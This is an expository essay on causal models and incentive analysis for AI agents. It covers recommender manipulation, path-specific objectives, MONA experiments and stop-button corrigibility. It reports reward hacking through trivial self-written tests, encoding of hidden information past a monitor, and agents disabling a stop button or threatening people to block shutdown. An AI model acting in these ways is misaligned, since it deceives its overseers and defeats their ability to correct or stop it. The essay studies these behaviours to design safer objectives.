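# Structural causal models and counterfactual reasoning as a framework for specifying AI agent behaviour

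## Structural causal models, decisions and utilities: the basic definitions

A structural causal model (SCM) is a mathematical description of a system in which a function computes each variable from its direct causes and a random input. One can use it to work out what would happen if someone changed part of the system, and what would have happened in a particular past case if that part had been different. The computer scientist Judea Pearl developed the theory in the 1990s and set it out in his book *Causality* (2000).

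AI safety researchers have since extended these models to describe agents, adding one kind of node for what an agent chooses and another for what it is trying to achieve. They did this because people often care how an agent gets its results. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey et al., 2021) gives the example of a system that recommends posts. Its designers want clicks, but they do not want the system to get them by shifting its users' opinions. A score that counts clicks does not distinguish clicks gained this way from any others. To rule them out, the designers first need a way to write down the path that led to a click.

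### Variables, functions and interventions

Take a delivery robot that can reach a customer by two routes. Route A is worth 10 if the robot arrives on time and 0 if it arrives late, and a storm, which has probability 0.2, makes it late. Route B is sheltered but slow, and is worth 7 whatever the weather. Four variables are enough: the storm S, the route R, lateness L and the value of the trip U. Their functions are:

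- S = E, where the random input E is 1 (a storm) with probability 0.2 and 0 otherwise.
- R = A, a standing instruction.
- L = 1 (late) if R = A and S = 1; otherwise L = 0.
- U = 7 if R = B; U = 10 if R = A and L = 0; U = 0 if R = A and L = 1.

Everitt and colleagues use Pearl's general definition, in which an SCM has four parts: a set of exogenous variables, which are random inputs from outside the model; a set of endogenous variables, whose values the model determines; one function for each endogenous variable; and a probability distribution over the exogenous variables. All the randomness comes from the exogenous variables. Once their values are set, the functions determine the endogenous variables one after another, because the definition forbids circular dependence. The probability of an event is the total probability of all the exogenous settings that lead to it. Strictly, R, L and U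 also have their own random inputs, but these have no effect here.

The graph of an SCM has an arrow from one variable to another whenever the first is an argument of the second's function. It shows which variables depend on which, but not the numbers involved. For the robot, the arrows run from S to L, R to L, R to U and L to U.

Two assumptions are easy to miss. The first is that the exogenous variables are independent of one another. Everitt and colleagues require this, so any correlation between two endogenous variables must come from arrows in the graph. Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2020), in *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*, drop the requirement and let two variables share a random input, which amounts to a hidden common cause. The second assumption is that each variable is clearly defined. Heckerman and Shachter (2013, dating from 1994), in *A Decision-Based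 View of Causality*, borrow a test for this from decision analysis, in which a clairvoyant who can see past, present and future should be able to tell which state the variable is in. For example, "late" fails this test unless it is defined as after a specific time on a specific clock.

An intervention, written do(X=x), sets the variable X to x from outside the model. It replaces X's function with the constant x and leaves every other function and the distribution of the random inputs unchanged. Under do(R=A), the robot's trip is worth 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8 on average. Under do(R=B) it is worth 7, so A is the better choice before the trip.

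Removing the old function also disconnects the variable from its usual causes, which is what distinguishes an intervention from an observation. Suppose a human driver used to make the deliveries and took B whenever she saw a storm. In her records, the trips on A are never late and are worth 10 each. A company that relied on these records and sent the robot down A every day would expect 10 per trip but average 8, because the records cover A only on the days when the driver chose it, while do(R=A) covers all days.

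The gap can reverse a conclusion. Bareinboim and colleagues construct a medical example in which 74% of the patients who took a drug survived, against 32% of those who did not. But if a health official gave the drug to everybody, 25% would survive, and if nobody got it, 40% would. The drug looks good because the physicians in the example prescribe it mostly to patients with a certain symptom. Only patients with a natural resistance to the disease have that symptom, so they were likely to survive anyway.

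### What would have happened

Suppose that the robot took A and arrived late. What would the trip have been worth on B? This counterfactual question concerns the same trip, with the same exogenous values and one thing changed. *Reasoning about causality in games* (Hammond, Fox and colleagues, 2023) gives Pearl's three-step procedure for answering such questions.

1. Abduction: infer the exogenous values from what one observed. The robot was late on A, and only a storm makes it late, so the probability of a storm rises from 0.2 to 1.
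2. Action: change the variable. Replace R = A with R = B.
3. Prediction: recompute the rest with the updated exogenous values. There is still a storm, but L is now 0 and U is 7.

So B would have given 7 instead of 0 on this trip. This does not mean that the robot chose badly, because A was worth more on average before the trip. The same model gives both the average and the counterfactual result.

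The first step can leave uncertainty about the exogenous variables. A trip on B is always worth 7, so the robot's owner learns nothing about the weather from it. The answer to "what would A have given?" is then 10 with probability 0.8 and 0 with probability 0.2. If the owner had also seen a storm, the answer would be 0. In general, the probability that U would have had a given value is the sum of the updated probabilities of all exogenous settings that produce that value in the changed model.

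Counterfactuals can also be nested, so that one variable takes the value it would have had under a separate intervention. For example, we can ask what the late trip on A would have been worth if the robot had been as punctual as it would have been on B. R stays at A, L takes its value under do(R=B), which is 0, and U is 10. The route stays the same and U rises from 0 to 10 only because L changes, so this isolates the part of a choice's effect that runs through lateness. Nesting makes queries easier to write more than it extends what they can express, because one can translate any nested counterfactual into ordinary ones, as Bareinboim and colleagues point out.

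Pearl arranged these kinds of question in three levels. Association concerns what an observation reveals, such as how often trips on A are late in the records. Intervention concerns what an action would do, such as how often the robot would be late if someone sent it down A. Counterfactuals concern what would have happened if something had been different in a case whose outcome is already known. Bareinboim and colleagues match the levels with seeing, doing and imagining. An SCM with all its functions specified can be used to answer questions at every level, but difficulties arise when only data are available.

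### Why experiments do not settle counterfactuals

Records alone could not show what A is worth on an average day, but a randomised trial could. If a coin toss decides whether the robot goes down A or B, then over many trips the averages for A and B will approach 8 and 7. In general, though, even a very large trial does not determine the counterfactuals.

Suppose now that both routes are exposed and that the robot would be late half the time on each. Each day's weather is then one of four types: it would delay the robot on neither route, on both, on A only, or on B only. The table gives two models that assign different probabilities to these types.

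| Weather on the day | Late on A? | Late on B? | Same storms | Opposite storms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delays neither route | no | no | 0.5 | 0 |
| Delays both routes | yes | yes | 0.5 | 0 |
| Delays A only | yes | no | 0 | 0.5 |
| Delays B only | no | yes | 0 | 0.5 |

In both models, a trial would show the robot arriving late half the time on route A and half the time on route B. More trials can't distinguish the models, because the robot can take only one route a day. The models also have the same graph. But if the robot arrives late on A, the same-storms model implies that it would certainly have been late on B too, while the opposite-storms model implies that it certainly would not have been.

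The four probabilities add up to 1, so three of them are free, but the trial supplies only two numbers, the rate of lateness on each route. Heckerman and Shachter make the same count for smoking and lung cancer. A person's health can depend on smoking in four ways (cancer in either case, in neither, only with smoking, only without it), so a model that can answer counterfactuals needs three separate probabilities. In general, a variable with r states whose causes can take q combinations of values has r to the power q types, so the count grows quickly. In the robot's case, if b is the probability of weather that delays both routes, the chance that B would also have been late is b divided by 0.5. The trial is compatible with any b from 0 to 0.5, so the counterfactual could have any probability from 0 to 1. It is not identifiable, which means that one cannot compute it from the available data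 and the stated assumptions without a further choice of model.

Someone who recorded the weather on each trial could tell these two models apart. But the weather would then be an ordinary variable of the model, and the same problem would arise for any randomness that remained unrecorded.

Bareinboim and colleagues' Causal Hierarchy Theorem establishes that this is the normal situation. If one draws an SCM at random from any smooth distribution, the probability that data from a lower level settle all the questions of a higher level is zero. Exceptions exist, and the robot's original problem contains one. The counterfactual there was identifiable because nothing about B varied. B was worth 7 on every trial, so it would also have been worth 7 on the day of the late trip.

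The difference between the two storm models doesn't matter for choosing tomorrow's route, since both give the same averages. It matters once an objective or a definition refers to what would have happened otherwise. Some statisticians would therefore keep such references out. Philip Dawid questioned in 2000 whether counterfactual statements are meaningful, given that no experiment can check them. His objection is strongest where the model is a guess about a world known only through data, because a counterfactual then depends partly on the modeller's own choice of functions. It is weaker where a designer has written the functions, as in a simulator, or where a science has established the mechanism, because the counterfactual can then be computed.

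### Adding decisions and utilities

So far, the route in the robot's model has had a function, R = A, like any other variable. This is awkward in a model of an agent, because the agent is supposed to choose the route.

Decision analysts already had a notation for such problems, the influence diagram, which Ronald Howard and James Matheson described in 1981. It is a graph with separate kinds of node for chance, decisions and value. Bielza, Gómez and Shenoy, in *A Review of Representation Issues and Modeling Challenges with Influence Diagrams*, date its introduction to the mid 1970s and call it a de facto standard for decision problems of this kind. Analysts drew the diagrams to help people make better decisions, whereas Everitt and colleagues use them to predict what a machine learning system will do if training makes it good at its objective.

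The arrows in an ordinary influence diagram need not represent causes. Heckerman and Shachter give the example of a bet on a fair coin. The chance of winning is one half whether one bets on heads or tails, so a diagram that leaves out the coin needs no arrow from the bet to the win. Yet on any given toss, switching the bet turns a win into a loss, just as switching routes does in the opposite-storms model. To capture such effects, they define the causal influence diagram, which imposes the stricter condition that no decision can further affect a node once its direct causes have their values. In the coin example, the diagram must therefore include an arrow from the bet to the win.

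Everitt and colleagues define a causal influence diagram (CID) as a causal graph without cycles whose nodes are chance nodes, decision nodes or utility nodes. Utility nodes have no outgoing arrows. An arrow into a decision node, called an information link, shows what the agent observes before it chooses. The robot's CID has S and L as chance nodes, R as the decision node and U as the utility node. No arrow enters R, so the robot chooses its route without seeing the weather.

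A structural causal influence model (SCIM) consists of a CID, exogenous variables, their distribution, and a function for every node except the decisions. Everitt and colleagues credit the idea to Dawid, who proposed it in 2002 as the "functional influence diagram". The robot's SCIM keeps the four functions given at the start, except for R = A.

A policy is a function that takes what the agent observes, plus a random input that lets it randomise, and returns a decision. Using the policy as the missing function turns the SCIM into an ordinary SCM, to which everything about interventions and counterfactuals applies. An optimal policy maximises the expected sum of the utility nodes. If the robot takes A with probability p and cannot see the weather, its expected utility is 8p + 7(1 − p) = 7 + p, so the optimal policy is always to take A.

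Adding an information link from S to R lets the robot see the weather before it leaves. No functions need to change, because R did not have one. The robot now has four deterministic policies.

| Policy | Utility in clear weather | Utility in a storm | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always A | 10 | 0 | 8 |
| Always B | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| A in clear weather, B in a storm | 10 | 7 | 9.4 |
| B in clear weather, A in a storm | 7 | 0 | 5.6 |

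The best of them is what the human driver did, and seeing the weather is worth 1.4 to the robot. Each row of the table is a different SCM made from the same SCIM.

When there are several decisions, each decision node has its own information links and its own rule, and the policy is the whole set of rules. Everitt and colleagues consider only one decision and note that longer problems can be reduced to this case by assuming policies for the later decisions. For several agents, Hammond and colleagues define structural causal games, building on the multi-agent influence diagrams of Daphne Koller and Brian Milch. Each agent in these games has its own decision and utility nodes, and the best policy for one agent can depend on the policies of the others.

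*The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes* (Benthall and Lujan, 2026) extends these definitions by adding constraints on decisions, for example that a consumer cannot spend more than she has. It also allows a model to repeat from one period to the next.

### Where the policy comes from

A SCIM does not specify a function for its decision node. That function, the policy, comes from outside the model: a designer, a training process, or an analyst who assumes that the agent is optimal selects it. Hammond and colleagues note that game-theoretic models in general are usually presented as problems to solve, with the solving left out of the model. Until a policy is selected, the probability that the robot takes action A is undefined. Saying that a particular robot follows the optimal policy is a further claim about that robot.

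*An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee, 2026) instead gives the action variable a function from the start. This function describes the behaviour of whoever or whatever has been acting so far, such as a physician, and an agent's policy is an intervention that replaces it. This set-up suits an agent that learns by watching others, but the new policy still comes from outside the model.

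The omission matters once the environment changes. Suppose the probability of a storm doubles to 0.4. A is now worth 6 on average, while B is still worth 7 (they break even at a storm probability of 0.3). If the change comes after the policy is selected, the robot keeps taking A and averages 6. If whoever selects the policy knows of the change beforehand, the robot takes B. Hammond and colleagues call these post-policy and pre-policy interventions, respectively. The plain SCIM does not contain the selection process, so they add mechanism variables, extra nodes that stand for the functions themselves, to represent both cases in one graph.

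A policy that randomises also leaves some counterfactuals undetermined. Suppose that the robot sees the weather and then takes either route with probability one half, whatever it has seen. One day it sees a storm and takes A. If it tosses a single coin before looking, it would also have taken A under a clear sky. If it uses a separate coin for each kind of weather, the chance that it would have taken A is one half. The two robots have the same probability of taking each route in every trial. In general, many different functions, usually infinitely many, produce the same random behaviour, and the agent's policy does not determine which one it uses. The counterfactual therefore has no answer without a convention, and Hammond and colleagues adopt the convention that the agent's random choices in different situations are independent.

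## A recommender that should not change its users' opinions

The causal influence diagram for the post recommender in *Agent Incentives* has five nodes. The first two are the user's original opinions and the system's model of them. An information link runs from the model to the third node, the decision about which posts to show. The posts and the original opinions together produce the fourth node, her influenced opinions, which are the ones she holds after reading. The posts and the influenced opinions produce the fifth, her clicks, which are the utility node. The posts affect clicks directly, because people click on what already interests them, and also by changing what interests them, which is the path the designers want to rule out.

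In an example by Koen Holtman, a researcher who designs agents that plan with counterfactuals, a system suggests five posts one after another, and the user leaves the site at the first one she does not click. She clicks on any post about cats with probability 0.5. She clicks on a first post about pandas with probability 0.4, but reading it makes her a panda enthusiast, and from then on she clicks on every panda post. Five cat posts yield 0.5 + 0.25 + 0.125 + 0.0625 + 0.03125, or about 0.97 clicks on average. Five panda posts yield five clicks with probability 0.4 and otherwise none, an average of 2.0. No mixed list does better, so a system that maximises clicks shows only panda posts.

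### Influence as a means

A nested counterfactual shows whether the user's new enthusiasm contributes to the clicks on panda posts or is only a by-product of showing them. In this counterfactual, the user still sees the panda posts but has the opinions she would have had if the system had shown cats. She never becomes an enthusiast, so she clicks on each panda post with probability 0.4, and the list yields 0.4 + 0.16 + 0.064 + 0.0256 + 0.01024, or about 0.66 clicks. The other 1.34 clicks came through the change in her opinions.

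Everitt and colleagues turn this comparison into a definition. Write X(d) for the value that a variable X would have if the decision were d. The agent has an instrumental control incentive on X, given what it observes, if for every optimal policy there is some d such that

E[utility with X set to X(d) | observations] ≠ E[utility | observations].

In the example, X is the user's opinions, d is the cat list, and the two sides are 0.66 and 2.0, so the recommender has the incentive. Everitt, Fox and colleagues, writing for the Causal Incentives Working Group, picture this by imagining that the agent has two copies of its decision, one that affects the world only through X and one that affects everything else. The incentive exists if the first copy affects utility.

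An older notion, value of control, applies to a variable X if the agent could gain utility by choosing the function that determines X, even if its decision cannot affect X. The user's original opinions can have value of control, but the recommender has no instrumental control incentive on them because its posts come too late to change them.

### Reading the incentive off the graph

Applying the definition requires knowing all the functions in the model, and designers seldom do. Everitt and colleagues prove that the graph alone is enough to identify where such an incentive could arise. A diagram with one decision permits an instrumental control incentive on X if and only if it contains a directed path from the decision to a utility node that passes through X. In the recommender's diagram, the influenced opinions and the clicks lie on such a path, but the original opinions and the system's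 model of them do not.

Half of this result is soundness, meaning that there is never an incentive without a path. If no directed path leads from the decision to X, then for every setting of the exogenous variables, X has the same value whatever the decision, so replacing X with X(d) changes nothing. If no directed path leads from X to a utility node, X(d) may differ from X, but the difference does not affect utility. In both cases the two expectations are equal.

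The test is also complete, meaning that for every graph that has the path, at least one set of functions produces the incentive. The proof constructs such a set, in which the decision is 0 or 1, each variable along the path copies the one before it, and everything else is 0. The best decision is 1, which gives a utility of 1. If X instead takes the value it would have had under the decision 0, the variables after it on the path copy that 0 and utility falls to 0. So no other test that uses only the graph could rule out the incentive for any more variables.

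A particular system can still have the path but lack the incentive. If panda enthusiasts clicked on later panda posts with probability 0.45 instead of 1, five panda posts would yield about 0.71 clicks and cat posts would be the best choice. Every arrow would still be in place, but the two expectations would be equal again because enthusiasm for pandas makes no difference to clicks on cat posts.

The test also doesn't measure how strong an incentive is, and it depends on having the right graph. Everitt and colleagues think the graph is easier to get right here than elsewhere, since many of the arrows follow from the designers' choice of inputs and objective. The definition also applies to optimal policies, and a trained system may not follow one.

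### Rewarding clicks that the original user would have made

The unwanted path has two steps, from posts to opinions and from opinions to clicks. *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (Carey, Langlois and colleagues, 2020) points out that designers can do little about the first step, because reading affects people. But designers choose what to reward, so they can remove the second. This paper and its later version, *Agent Incentives*, both propose rewarding predicted clicks instead of actual ones. A separately trained model predicts the clicks from the posts and the model of the user's original opinions. In the new diagram, no arrow runs from the influenced opinions to the utility node, so the path test rules out an instrumental control incentive on them. The path from posts to predicted clicks remains, so the system still has a reason to pick posts that the user will like.

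For Holtman's user, the redesigned objective values the cat list at 0.97 and the panda list at 0.66, the same figure the nested counterfactual gave, so the system shows cats. Actual clicks fall from 2.0 to 0.97 per visit. Holtman describes the result as a kind of short-sightedness, in which the system invests less in changing opinions than a click maximiser would.

The diagram still has an arrow from posts to opinions, though. If every available post changes people's minds about something, the user's opinions will change whatever the system's objective is. The redesign makes the system indifferent to such changes but does not prevent them.

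Everitt and colleagues stress that the predictor has to predict what the original user would click, without the effect of earlier posts mixed in. They suggest training it on how many clicks each post gets when the system offers that post alone. Carey and colleagues mention two options, treating posts as independent of one another or training on data in which each user saw a single post. Holtman objects that posts are not independent in practice (the panda posts, for example, are not) and that one post per user leaves little data to learn from. Real platforms also estimate a person's opinions by pooling the clicks of many similar users. Those users have already read many recommended posts, so it is hard to say which opinions they held originally.

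A predictor that keeps learning from live data could restore the incentive without any change to the diagram. Everitt, Fox and colleagues describe this effect in actor-critic systems, where an actor chooses actions and a critic scores them. The actor's utility is the critic's score, so the single-decision test finds no path through the state of the world. But the critic adjusts its scores to match actual rewards, and the actor ends up choosing actions as if it were trying to control the state. A recommender has the same structure if its click predictor retrains on people whose opinions the recommender has already shifted.

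### When opinions and knowledge change together

In 2021 Stuart Armstrong and Rebecca Gorman argued that the redesign can fail even when its designers follow the method correctly. Their example is a mobile game that earns money by selling weapons to players. The system chooses each new player's opponent. If it matches her with a much stronger player who carries an expensive weapon, she loses, concludes that the weapon was the reason, and buys it. To remove this incentive, the designers apply the same construction as before and reward the system for the purchases it predicts from the player's original ranking of the weapons, rather than from her ranking after the match.

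But the match also teaches her how to play. In Armstrong and Gorman's first version, the system chooses between an opponent with a plain longsword and one with a flashy sword that costs more but is no better. Either opponent teaches her that swords are useful, so only her ranking of the swords differs, because the flashy one impresses her. When her ranking is held at its original value, the system predicts that she will buy the cheaper longsword after either match. The redesign therefore works, because the system gains nothing by choosing the flashy opponent.

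If the flashy weapon is a mace instead of a sword, it is still no better than the longsword, but a player handles it differently. Someone who loses to a mace therefore learns something about using maces, so knowledge and ranking now change together.

| Opponent's weapon | Skill the player picks up | Her ranking afterwards | What she buys |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longsword | sword | weapons equal | longsword |
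| Mace | mace | mace overrated | mace |
| Mace | mace | weapons equal (original) | never observed |

The redesigned objective depends on the third row, but the system has data only for the first two. Those rows fit two models equally well: one in which players buy the weapon they rank highest, and one in which they buy the weapon they know how to use. If the system uses the first model, it predicts a longsword purchase in the third row and has no reason to push maces. If it uses the second, it predicts a mace purchase and keeps matching new players with mace carriers, as it did under the original objective. More data of the same kind would not help, because every match changes both a player's ranking of the weapons and which ones they know how to use. Some third-row cases may come from unusual players, such as an artist who ignores a weapon's power and buys the mace for its looks, but the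 system would then base its treatment of everyone on people like her.

Everitt and his co-authors conceded that an agent may change a variable as a side effect even without a control incentive, and that this is especially likely when the variable shares information with utility. They replied that the concept captures the agent's instrumental goals, the things it would influence as a means to an end. They therefore changed the name from "control incentive", which Carey and colleagues had used, to "instrumental control incentive" in the 2021 paper, which explicitly excludes side effects. Armstrong answered that when two variables share information, an agent can learn to behave exactly as if it were manipulating the protected one, which defeats the purpose of the construction.

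The disagreement is partly about which model is true. If players buy what they can use, then teaching them to use the mace is the means and the inflated ranking is a by-product. The definition classifies this case correctly, even though the player still ends up with a false belief. But if players buy what they rank highest, and the system has wrongly learned to attribute purchases to their skills, then the manipulation itself raises the predicted purchases. In that case Armstrong is right, and the path test cannot detect the problem, because the designers' graph no longer describes what the predictor computes. Carey and colleagues had warned of something similar, writing that the absence of an incentive on one variable means little in practice if another variable can serve as its proxy.

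Holtman's remedy is to hold knowledge at its original value too, like the ranking. A designer who keeps holding more variables constant gradually removes every means the system has of raising sales. At that point, Holtman remarks, it would be simpler to pick opponents at random.

### Cutting paths out of an objective

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, generalise the redesign and name the assumption that the mace example violates. They divide the state of the world into a robust part, for which designers can write a reward, and a delicate part, where a reward is hard to specify and deliberate influence can easily do harm. Political beliefs are their main example. It might be unethical to specify which beliefs a system should promote, and a system with an incentive to change them could do damage. Their other examples are the physical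 implementation of a reward function, which an agent could alter so that it no longer penalises the alteration, and a market price, which the law forbids traders to manipulate.

Taking away the incentive makes an agent safe only if the delicate state is also stable, meaning that actions not aimed at it are unlikely to harm it. The paper compares such a state to a puzzle box that comes apart when pressed the right way in the right spots but survives being used as a mallet. Beliefs that have withstood years of competing influences may be stable in this sense, but the mace player's ranking is not, because an ordinary match is enough to distort it.

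The objective relies on Pearl's path-specific effects. An ordinary causal effect compares an action with a default action and lets the difference spread along every arrow. A path-specific effect lets the difference spread only along chosen arrows, while the others carry the values they would have carried under the default. Farquhar and colleagues cut every arrow into the delicate state from the agent's present and future actions and from the robust state, but keep the arrows out of the delicate state. To score an action, they assume a policy for the agent's later actions, work out how the delicate state would develop under the default, and compute the action's utility with the delicate state held to that course.

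If the default for Holtman's user is the cat list, this procedure again gives the panda list a value of 0.66. The objective contains no penalty for changing her opinions and no reward for keeping them fixed. If a television programme made her a panda enthusiast, the system's estimate of her opinions would reflect this, and it would show her pandas.

To compute the objective, the designers need a causal graph, a division of the state into delicate and robust parts, at least partial observation of the delicate part, and a default. They also need two values of the same variable for the same user at the same time, which experiments cannot supply. For example, good recommendations increase a user's loyalty to the site, so she visits more often, and the designers want to keep this path. More visits also lead her to read more and change her opinions more, and the designers want to cut that path.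 The objective therefore uses her loyalty under the new action along the first path and her loyalty under the default along the second, but any real user has only one of the two. Avin, Shpitser and Pearl proved in 2005 that a path-specific effect is not identifiable from experiments when a variable must take two values in this way, which happens with the recommender as soon as the effects extend beyond a single step. The designers can compute both values and combine them in a simulator, but elsewhere they need further assumptions about how the counterfactuals relate.

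Farquhar and colleagues offer three ways to approximate the default course of the delicate state. The best founded is to simulate its course under a policy that the designers trust. If they can't do that, they can write a rule for how the state tends to change by itself, or freeze it at its present value. The recommender that is rewarded for predicted clicks is an example of freezing. All three approximations remove the directed path, and therefore the incentive, even where the estimate is poor.

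They first tried the method in a toy problem, in which an agent tries to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way round earns 1. The short way earns 10, but a person is standing on it, and the agent can push the person into the river. An agent that maximises reward pushes the person, takes the short way and earns 10. When the person's position is treated as the delicate state and frozen at "on the path", the short way appears to be worth 0, so the agent takes the long way and earns 1. When this agent was made to act at random a tenth of the time, it sometimes pushed the person in by accident and then took the short way, because it responds to the person's actual position. Its average reward was 1.43. On a corrected score that subtracts 11 for each push, it averaged 0.9, compared with −1 for the reward-maximising agent.

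The second experiment used a simulated recommender that Krueger, Maharaj and Leike built in 2020. It has ten types of user and ten types of article. A click makes a user more loyal, and every user becomes more interested in whatever the system shows them. Small neural networks make the recommendations, and every ten steps, copies of the best performers replace the worst. This selection favours networks whose users have become predictable. Farquhar and colleagues treated preferences as delicate and loyalty as robust, and computed the selection score with preferences held to their default course.

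Over 100 runs, all three approximations slowed the drift of preferences, with the simulated trusted policy slightly ahead. Accuracy barely fell, loyalty changed as much as before, and training took less than 15% longer. Preferences still drifted, however. Even random recommendations moved them somewhat, and an accurate recommender moves them faster because it keeps showing people the same topics. The experiment supports the claim that the objective removes the drift that comes from selection. It also shows how much drift can remain in an unstable environment, and the authors know of no general way to prove that an environment is stable.

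### Objectives that stop at the next step

Myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval (MONA), a more recent training method from Google DeepMind, cuts the path at a different place (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025). Ordinary reinforcement learning trains each action on all the rewards that follow it, whereas MONA uses only the immediate reward plus an approval score, which is an overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be later. The overseer must make this estimate without seeing what the action led to.

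In the causal influence diagram, the later rewards are then no longer utility nodes for the present action. The authors use the path test to show that an ordinary agent has an instrumental control incentive on the states and rewards of every later step, while a MONA agent has one only on those of the current step. They regard the recommender with predicted clicks as a special case of MONA with no reward from the environment, only the prediction.

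In one experiment, a language model (Gemini 1.5 Flash) first wrote test cases for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. It earned reward for valid and correct tests, whether or not they covered the problem, and then for passing its own tests. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, it learned to write trivial tests, such as a set that all had the same correct output, and then code that passed them without solving the problem. Under MONA, with the same rewards, it scored lower on the measured reward but higher on held-out tests. The pattern held over ten runs of each method.

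In a second experiment, a model summarised a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then decided on the loan from its summary alone. In the data, nationality predicted the correct decision every time, while cash flow did so 70% of the time. Ordinary training produced summaries that conveyed nationality through their tone, although a monitor penalised any mention of it. When only the nationality in an application was changed, this model's performance fell sharply, but the MONA model's did not. In a further test, the approval score came from passing each summary to a frozen copy of the decision maker instead of from the overseer's judgement, and the model went back to encoding nationality. Approval now depended on what the summary caused, so the diagram again had a path from the summary through the later decision to utility.

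*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) examines approval scores that come from a trained model, as they would in most practical systems. Camera Dropbox is a small grid world where an agent should push one box into a hole, but it can block a camera and collect the reward twice. In the original team's released results, the ordinary agent did this in 91.5% of cases, while the MONA agent, with ideal approval, never did and behaved as intended in 99.9%. With learned approval, Heath's best agent never cheated either, but it behaved as intended in only 11.9% of cases. Heath trained for at most 3,072 steps, compared with about a million in the original, and attributes the failures to too little optimisation. The agent may not have learned enough to cheat, so the absence of cheating is weak evidence that learned approval is safe.

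MONA does not remove the incentive for influence that increases reward within a single step. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of clickbait, which attracts clicks now but later erodes users' trust in the site. A recommender that looks one step ahead always shows clickbait, while one with a longer horizon learns to avoid it. Shortening the horizon thus removes the incentive for slow campaigns like the panda list but may create one for quick tricks. Path-specific objectives avoid this problem because they cut the path through opinions at every step, but unlike MONA, they need a causal model of those opinions.

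### Whose preferences should count

Every version of the redesign judges the system by preferences it did not influence, either the user's original ones or those she would have had by default. Carroll and colleagues question whether this is the right standard. They count a policy as influencing a person if her preferences develop differently than they would have if the system had done nothing. This definition is broader than an instrumental control incentive because it includes side effects.

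In one of their examples, a system can expose a man called Bob to conspiracy theories. He rates this at −100 beforehand, but once he believes the theories he rates further exposure at +100. If the system scores each moment by Bob's preferences at that moment, it converts him whenever it plans more than two steps ahead. If it scores everything by his initial preferences, it leaves him alone, which seems right. But if Bob already believes the theories when the system first meets him, a system with the same objective keeps him a believer, and if he changes his mind, it works to change it back.

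Scoring by initial preferences can even favour influence that the person comes to regret. Another of their characters, Derek, badly wants to be a poet but would hate the life once he had it. A system that scores by his initial preferences pushes him into poetry and keeps him there, although he would later rate that life at −10 per step. The system causes his later aversion even though the path test finds no instrumental control incentive on it, because the aversion plays no part in the objective.

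Carroll and colleagues link Farquhar, Carey and Everitt's proposal to a different standard, the preferences that the person would have had without the system. This standard allows for natural changes of mind, so it avoids holding Bob to his current views. But Derek still ends up in poetry, and the system gets no credit for helping people to improve on the views they would have reached alone, as teachers and therapists do. They compare eight objectives and find that each one either permits objectionable influence or is too cautious to be useful. The most careful of them allows influence only if every set of preferences the person could come to have would favour the policy over inaction, and in Bob's case no policy except inaction meets that condition.

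*Constructive Alignment* (2026) proposes to limit the change itself. The designers choose a baseline policy, compare the preferences expected under it with those expected under the actual system, and cap the distance between the two over a given period. Where they cannot observe preferences, they can compare the choices people would make in a fixed situation. This limit would cover the drift that continued in the simulated recommender after the incentive was gone. It needs a baseline, just as path-specific objectives need a default, and the paper acknowledges that the appropriate baseline varies with a person's culture and stage of life. The distance is also the same whether or not the change is welcome, so a reader who was delighted to discover pandas would count as much toward the limit as one who had been drawn into a conspiracy theory.

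## An agent with a stop button and an editable reward function

Designers may want to protect their own ability to correct a system, as well as users' opinions, which the recommender's designers wanted to protect. Suppose a robot receives a reward of 10 if it finishes a job and 0 if its owner stops it first. She presses the stop button with probability 0.5, and the robot can disable the button beforehand, which reduces its reward by 1. If the robot plans with an accurate model, its expected reward is 10 − 1 = 9 if it disables the button and 0.5 × 10 = 5 if it doesn't, so it disables the button. It would do so at any press probability above 0.1.

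In *Corrigibility*, Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) introduced the term "corrigible" for an agent that cooperates with correction. They looked for a utility function under which an agent shuts down when someone presses the button, has no incentive to prevent or cause a press, builds other agents only if they obey too, and otherwise pursues its task. They argue that a penalty for tampering is not enough, because an agent with an incentive to mislead its programmers will search for deceptions the penalty does not cover, so they wanted an agent that never has that incentive.

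### Planning in an altered world

In *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems*, Holtman (2021) removes the incentive by changing the model the agent plans in. His agents work in four steps.

1. Learn a model of how the environment responds to actions, using a record of past states and actions.
2. Alter the model in a way the designers have chosen. The result is the planning world.
3. Find the policy that earns the most reward in the planning world.
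4. Perform that policy's next action in the real world, then repeat.

The real agent has a mode, either "go" or "stop". Pressing the stop button switches it to "stop", and from then on it does nothing. The planning world has no such mode, so people there can still press the button, but pressing it never interrupts the agent. The agent's expected reward in the planning world is 10 if it leaves the button alone and 9 if it disables it, so it leaves the button alone. In reality, the owner still stops the agent half the time, and its average reward is 5.

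Holtman calls the altered model counterfactual, but in Pearl's terms the alteration is closer to an intervention on a model of the future, because the agent is not revisiting a past case. Data cannot settle a counterfactual, but that problem does not arise here because the designers write the alteration themselves. The agent learns the rest of the planning world, however, and can get it wrong. If the learned model is wrong about what an action does, the robot may damage the button by accident.

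Holtman distinguishes the agent in the planning world from the real agent. Only the planning-world agent has the reward function, and in its world the button does not reduce reward. The real agent just carries out the resulting action. Holtman uses this distinction to answer the objection that a clever enough robot would notice that the button reduces its reward. The answer is convincing for a system built from separate parts, with a planner that receives only the altered model. It is less convincing for a neural network trained as a whole, because designers cannot locate a planning world in the network and check what it contains. Holtman thinks that training a network to imitate such a planner is possible in theory but could take impractically long.

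The same design also stops the agent automatically after a fixed time, or if its expected utility in the planning world exceeds a limit. Exceeding that limit might mean that the agent has found a way to become very powerful.

### Direct and indirect incentives

The altered model removes what Holtman calls the direct incentive to control the stop button, which exists because a press would stop the agent from earning reward. The agent can still have an indirect incentive, where controlling the button helps it in some other way. In Holtman's example, a paperclip-making agent considers threatening people until they help. The people in its planning world believe the button works, because the model gives them the same beliefs as real people, so they are more likely to give in if the agent first blocks their way to the button. Blocking their way can then be part of the best plan, even though pressing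 the button would have no effect in that world.

If the agent predicts that its overseers will always reach the button in time, this incentive disappears. If it expects them to be too late, the limit on expected utility may keep it from acting, but Holtman does not claim this is certain.

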